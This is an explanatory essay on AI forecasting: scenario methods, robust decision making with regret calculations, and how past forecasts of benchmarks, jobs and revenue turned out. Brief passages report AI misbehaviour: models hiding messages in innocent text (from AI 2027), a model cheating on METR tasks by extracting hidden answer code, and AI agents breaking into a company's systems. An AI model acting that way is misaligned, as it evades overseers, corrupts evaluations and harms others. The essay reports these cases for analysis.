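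The conjunction problem counts against the exact story, though, and much less against its conclusion, which other routes may reach. In AI 2027, for example, models stop reasoning in English by the spring of 2027 and start using long lists of numbers that people can't read. The team notes that if this doesn't happen, something similar might, such as models learning to pass hidden messages in innocent-looking text. If a substitute turns up half the time when a step fails, an 80% step becomes a 90% step, and the chance of getting through all five rises from 33% to 59%. (Not every step has a substitute. The team admits that if models keep reasoning in mostly honest English, the story should be a good deal more optimistic.)

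Lifland told Filan that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but he thinks detail is worth having even when it is unlikely. The claim that "AI will change everything" is nearly impossible to refute, and a minister could not use it to decide what to do. Because the team committed to specific curves, dates and multipliers, titotal could criticize its work in detail and the team could grade its own predictions. The team compares the exercise to an American military war game over Taiwan, which is useful even if that exact war never happens. It also offered prizes for the best rival scenarios, which was sensible because people who have read only one detailed story will find it hard to picture anything else.

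### Sets of scenarios

Many organisations write several scenarios at once so that no single one looks like the prediction. The European think tank CFG built a set on advanced AI using expert groups and morphological analysis, in which writers list the main uncertainties, list a few ways each could turn out, and discard combinations that could not occur together. Four uncertainties with three outcomes each give 81 combinations, which is too many for readers, so the writers have to pick a handful. CFG calls its approach pragmatic and does not claim that others could apply it everywhere.

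The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers a wide range of possibilities in less detail. It describes three plausible courses for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

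Such a range commits its writers to very little. Readers can accept it whether they think acceleration has a 5% or a 60% chance, which is useful when people who disagree must approve the same document.

But scenarios without stated probabilities still tend to imply them. Many readers will treat three paths as about equally likely, or pick the middle one. If the writers split acceleration into "fast" and "explosive", readers who weight the paths equally would raise its probability from a third to a half, though nothing about AI would have changed. Calling a path "plausible" also implies that it passes some minimum probability, even if nobody writes the number down. Leaving an outcome off the list implies that it falls below that minimum. LEAP, for example, had no scenario for people who expected less progress than its "slow" one, which included household robots. The International AI Safety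 Report itself also cites forecasters' odds on a burst of very rapid progress.

In their economic survey, Karger and colleagues explicitly asked respondents how likely each scenario was. That works well for research, but it doesn't help a government whose advisers give very different answers.

### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making starts with the decision and leaves the argument about odds until the end. Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed it for long-term policy, where that argument may never finish. It goes roughly like this:

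1. The people involved list what they could do, what they want to achieve and what they don't know.
2. Analysts work out how each plan would turn out in a large number of futures, often thousands, usually with a computer model.
3. They look for the futures in which a plan does badly and describe what those futures have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with its weak points, for instance by adding a signal that would trigger a change of course, and test it again.
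5. The decision makers compare the plans that remain, and ask whether the futures in which each one fails are likely enough to worry about.

In an invented example, a government can wait to see how AI develops, or it can prepare now by training inspectors and securing its computer systems. AI progress may be slow or fast. The results are in arbitrary units of benefit, and a plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best plan in the same future.

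| Plan | Result if slow | Result if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | −50 | 0 | 70 |
| Prepare | 6 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

If progress is slow, a government that prepared ends up 4 units worse off than if it had waited. If progress is fast, a government that waited ends up 20 − (−50) = 70 units worse off than if it had prepared. The largest regret is 4 from preparing and 70 from waiting, so a cautious government would prepare.

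It can also calculate how unlikely fast progress would have to be for waiting to make sense. If *p* is the chance of fast progress, the two plans are equally good on average when

4 × (1 − *p*) = 70 × *p*

which gives *p* = 4/74, or about 5.4%. Waiting is better only if the chance is below that. One minister might put it at 10% and another at 90%, and they could argue about it for years, but both should vote to prepare.

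Measures with large downsides are much harder to agree on. Suppose preparing meant halting AI development for a year, and the loss of useful products lowered the result under slow progress from 6 to −20. The regret in that case would rise from 4 to 30, and the break-even chance of rapid progress would rise to 30/100, or 30%. Many informed people have estimates on each side of that figure. In Karger and colleagues' survey, no group's average estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030 was above 18%, while Lifland and colleagues, who want an industry-wide pause, think a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is more likely than not. These forecasts concern different levels of AI, but the disagreement is real, and the method does not remove it.

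### Who chooses the futures

The choice of which futures to include in the table can determine the answer. Suppose an opponent of preparing adds a third future, in which the government's preparations alarm a rival country and start a dangerous race. In that future, waiting still yields 10, but preparing yields −200. The largest regret from preparing is now 210, three times the largest regret from waiting. A government that minimizes its largest regret would switch to waiting, even if the new future had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

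Counting futures doesn't solve this, because the count gives a probability only if all the futures are equally likely. An analyst who reports that preparing does well in 900 out of 1,000 simulated futures has not claimed that they are, so the result does not mean a 90% chance of success.

Defenders of the method reply that the list of futures is at least open to everyone. Opponents can add futures to it, as this one did, but they can't easily see what an expert left out of an estimate of "20%". The method also uses far more futures than the few that fit in a report, partly so that no single author's imagination limits the result.

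A better answer to the worst-case problem is to work out how likely the bad future would have to be to change the decision. This still uses probabilities, but only where the decision depends on them. Suppose that without the dangerous race, there is a 20% chance of fast progress. Preparing is then better than waiting by 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 4 = 10.8 units on average. If the race starts, preparing is 210 units worse than waiting, so it remains the better plan unless the chance of a race is above 10.8 ÷ 220.8, or about 5%. The government can then ask diplomats whether a 5% chance is realistic, which is easier than estimating the probability of every future.

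Using regret also stops unavoidable catastrophes from influencing the choice of plan. If AI destroys everything whatever the government does, both plans have the same result, so the regret is zero. A catastrophe affects the choice only to the extent that a plan could prevent it or make it less severe.

### Plans for fast and slow AI

Worked applications of robust decision making to AI policy are hard to find, but people apply the same idea informally. Mowshowitz, for example, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than rapid progress in 2027 would allow, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

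Some policies plausibly pass both tests. Better computer security would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's systems, and it would be vital if AI became much more capable. A year-long halt does well only in some futures, so a government could draft the law and train inspectors now, and require companies to stop only if AI's contribution to their research exceeded an agreed level.

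A trigger like that needs a measurement people trust. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to produce its estimate, but according to Mother Jones, companies still decide whether to grant such access. A legal right to inspect would have few downsides if progress turned out to be slow. Without one, a government might not find out in time that progress was fast.

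## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Some forecasters of AI progress made numerical predictions for dates that have now passed, so their accuracy can be checked. They mostly underestimated benchmark scores. Several well-known predictions about professions and jobs overestimated AI's impact, and very few careful forecasts of AI's social effects have reached their target dates.

### The 2022 tournament

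The superforecasters and experts who argued about extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast much nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about language model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

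| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad gold happened, so the outcome counts as 1. The superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. If we treat all four outcomes as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters average 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. That comparison is a bit harsh, because all four outcomes favored fast progress, and a forecaster who always predicted fast progress would have scored very well without knowing anything about AI.

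Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but worse on some climate questions. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore come as much from optimism about technology as from knowledge of it.

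Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat extending the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, had mentioned a similar finding from political science, where experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

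A sample of educated members of the public did worse than the tournament's participants by 1.82 standard deviations, about the distance between the middle of a group and its 3rd percentile. This is a reason to side with the experts where LEAP's public disagrees with them, though most of the 38 questions were not about AI.

People had underestimated AI progress on benchmarks before the tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had superforecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Their forecasts were much too low, and forecasters were too low again in his follow-up for 2023. AI experts expected even less progress than the forecasters did, the reverse of the tournament's result, so we can't safely conclude that either group is generally better at forecasting AI. In his review, *AI forecasting two years in*,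 Steinhardt is nevertheless fairly hopeful about experts. He trusts the probabilities they write down for a contest more than their informal remarks, and thinks some training and the right incentives could make their forecasts accurate.

### Forecasts that AI overtook early

In LEAP's survey of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

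The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant about two. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in 20. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, and the more models are tested, the more likely it is that one will score that high by luck. The experts do seem to have been too cautious, but three extra problems are not much evidence of how badly they misjudged AI.

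LEAP's time-horizon question is a better test. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the Mythos preview raised the record to 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December, and a further 13% rise would pass the superforecasters'.

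If the record had kept doubling every 131 days, it would have passed 3.5 hours by early June and would reach about 11 hours at the end of December. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that the exponential trend had continued for some capabilities. All three medians were therefore very probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three, though this judgment relies on the trend rather than on a published 80% figure above 3.5 hours.

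Scoring this forecast also depends on how METR measures time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them after allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. If the same correction applies to the Mythos figure, it rises to between 4 and 4.6 hours, and AI had passed every group's median before the survey ended. Newer models are even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,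 notes that METR's interval for the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is so wide that almost any forecast would fall within it.

Equal numbers of doublings may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

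People close to the field may also have underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR studied Anthropic and found that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

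### Predictions that expected too much

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since conceded that he was wrong about the timing and said that he meant only the reading of images. He was forecasting both what AI could do and what hospitals would do as a result. Even if a system read a certain kind of scan better than a person, hospitals could still need radiologists to choose the scan, talk to the surgeon and take responsibility for mistakes.

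Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify whose code. The prediction was clearly too fast for the software industry as a whole, but much closer for companies like his own. Writing code is also only part of a programmer's work, so it is easy to read too much into the prediction. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Because he said "could", the warning can't be shown to be wrong even when that period ends in 2030.

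Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has predicted ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen told him that two or three people with AI might run such a company in about two and a half years, Altman thought it could happen sooner. LEAP asked experts a stricter version of the question, about when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Altman and LEAP's experts could both be right, because the companies in LEAP's question would be worth ten times as much.

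AI 2027 made forecasts that were much easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to 75%. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, they would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 75%, they would arrive in the autumn of 2027, close to Kokotajlo's August forecast for full coding automation. These dates assume a constant pace, which the team does not expect.

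Readers had noticed the shortfall early. Shortly after GPT-5's release, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the end of that month. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, which was roughly half the expected gain. Another commenter read the scenario's accelerating curve as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The Mythos preview, which arrived earlier than LEAP's panel had expected, had still not quite reached that in May 2026.

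Being a quarter to a third too fast is a fairly small error compared with the tournament's 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad. Naam argues that such forecasts badly overestimate how much real-world work AI does, but even he calls many of the forecasters' predictions stunningly accurate. However, 2025 was the easiest part of the scenario to predict, because the team mostly extended existing trends. The scenario's claims about government, espionage and a loss of control concern later years.

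### Capabilities and social effects

Few forecasters have predicted both AI's abilities and its effects and then seen the results. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people made both kinds of prediction for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
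|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

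(After OpenAI announced its o3 model, during the survey, the starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench rose to 24% and 71.7%, so some people had an easier task than others.)

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, with one large miss on Cybench. They were further off on revenue, which was nearly twice what they expected, and on public concern, which was less than a third of what they expected. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the whole miss. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

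Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, which gives an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. A fourth forecast, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework. Forecasts about society, unlike those about solving a mathematics problem, often depend on definitions that an institution can change, such as a government's definition of unemployment.

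The tournament's forecasters did poorly on capabilities, and they had to look about three years ahead instead of one, so the results don't show that people forecast capabilities well and social effects badly. The survey's respondents overestimated one measure of AI's wider effects and underestimated the other, which gives no sign of a general bias towards expecting too much or too little. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from, which seems plausible. It also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models become impressive as fast as optimists about AI progress predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The revenue figures count against his view, at least if customers pay for what they find useful.

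Most forecasts about society can't be checked yet. The tournament's 38 questions included AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, but its questions on labour force participation and the software industry's share of American GDP can't be checked until 2030. LEAP's main questions about work and AI's overall impact concern 2030, 2040 or 2050. One of its first social forecasts to be checked will be for 2026, when the median expert expected the share of inexperienced people among new hires at 15 large technology companies to remain near 7%. In 2010, Lee made a bet with a friend about autonomous vehicles, which he did not win until March 2026.

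### What near-term accuracy says about 2040

A forecaster who did well on 2025 deserves more trust about 2027. She deserves only a little more about 2040, partly because a few related successes are weak evidence of skill. If *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. The tournament's four AI outcomes all depended on the rapid improvement of language models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7 (an invented but reasonable figure), they would be worth only 4 ÷ 3.1 = 1.3 independent forecasts. Someone who happened to expect better language models would get all four right at once.

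The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and compared their estimates of long-term risks this century. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Skill at short-term questions may have nothing to do with skill at long-term ones. But 38 questions measure skill poorly, which could hide a weak relationship.

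The AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion. About half of its respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and the others expected this later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AI will take decades to reach the level described in the survey, while Lifland expected it much sooner. Epoch AI thinks they disagree largely about how closely benchmarks track progress towards such machines, and next year's scores will not settle that question.

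Selection also distorts the record. Researchers usually write a new test when models have mastered the old one, so scores on the tests that forecasters are asked about tend to have most of their rise still ahead. Forecasters who expect a quick rise will then look accurate. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through social media and its own newsletter, and three-quarters of them gave a chance of more than 10% that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Respondents with those views were likely to do well in a year of fast progress. Selection affects informal predictions differently. People still quote Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was wrong, but few remember the forecasters who said in 2016 that radiology would carry on much as before.

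The most serious difficulty is that AI's place in society in 2040 will depend on more than the computing power, algorithms and spending that largely determine next year's benchmark scores. It will also depend on laws, wars, the willingness of firms to reorganise, and what AI does to research itself. Extending trends worked well in the tournament, but a forecast for 2040 depends heavily on which trend one extends. If the American economy kept growing at its recent rate of a little over 2% a year, 2040 would be ordinary. If the 80% time horizon kept doubling every 131 days from its level in May 2026, AI would by 2040 be able to do tasks that take a person about three billion years of work. That number is meaningless, so something has to change before then, and we can't learn what from the forecasts that have already come due.

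Forecasts that resolve in 2030 will help show whether the experts or the superforecasters were more accurate, though some will be stronger evidence if they turn out one way than the other. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91) if he doesn't.

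AI systems now make forecasts too, and their record has some of the same weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on questions drawn from databases and prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. LEAP's median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the human score by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. But Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score comes from a single round in 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the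 institute also admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy the market prices they see. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had clearly beaten those prices, and neither had the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known outcomes are mostly short-term, so even real parity would be little evidence of how well AI systems can forecast 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a verified treaty to slow AI down. They answered 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that the question was outside the range of things they were probably good at.
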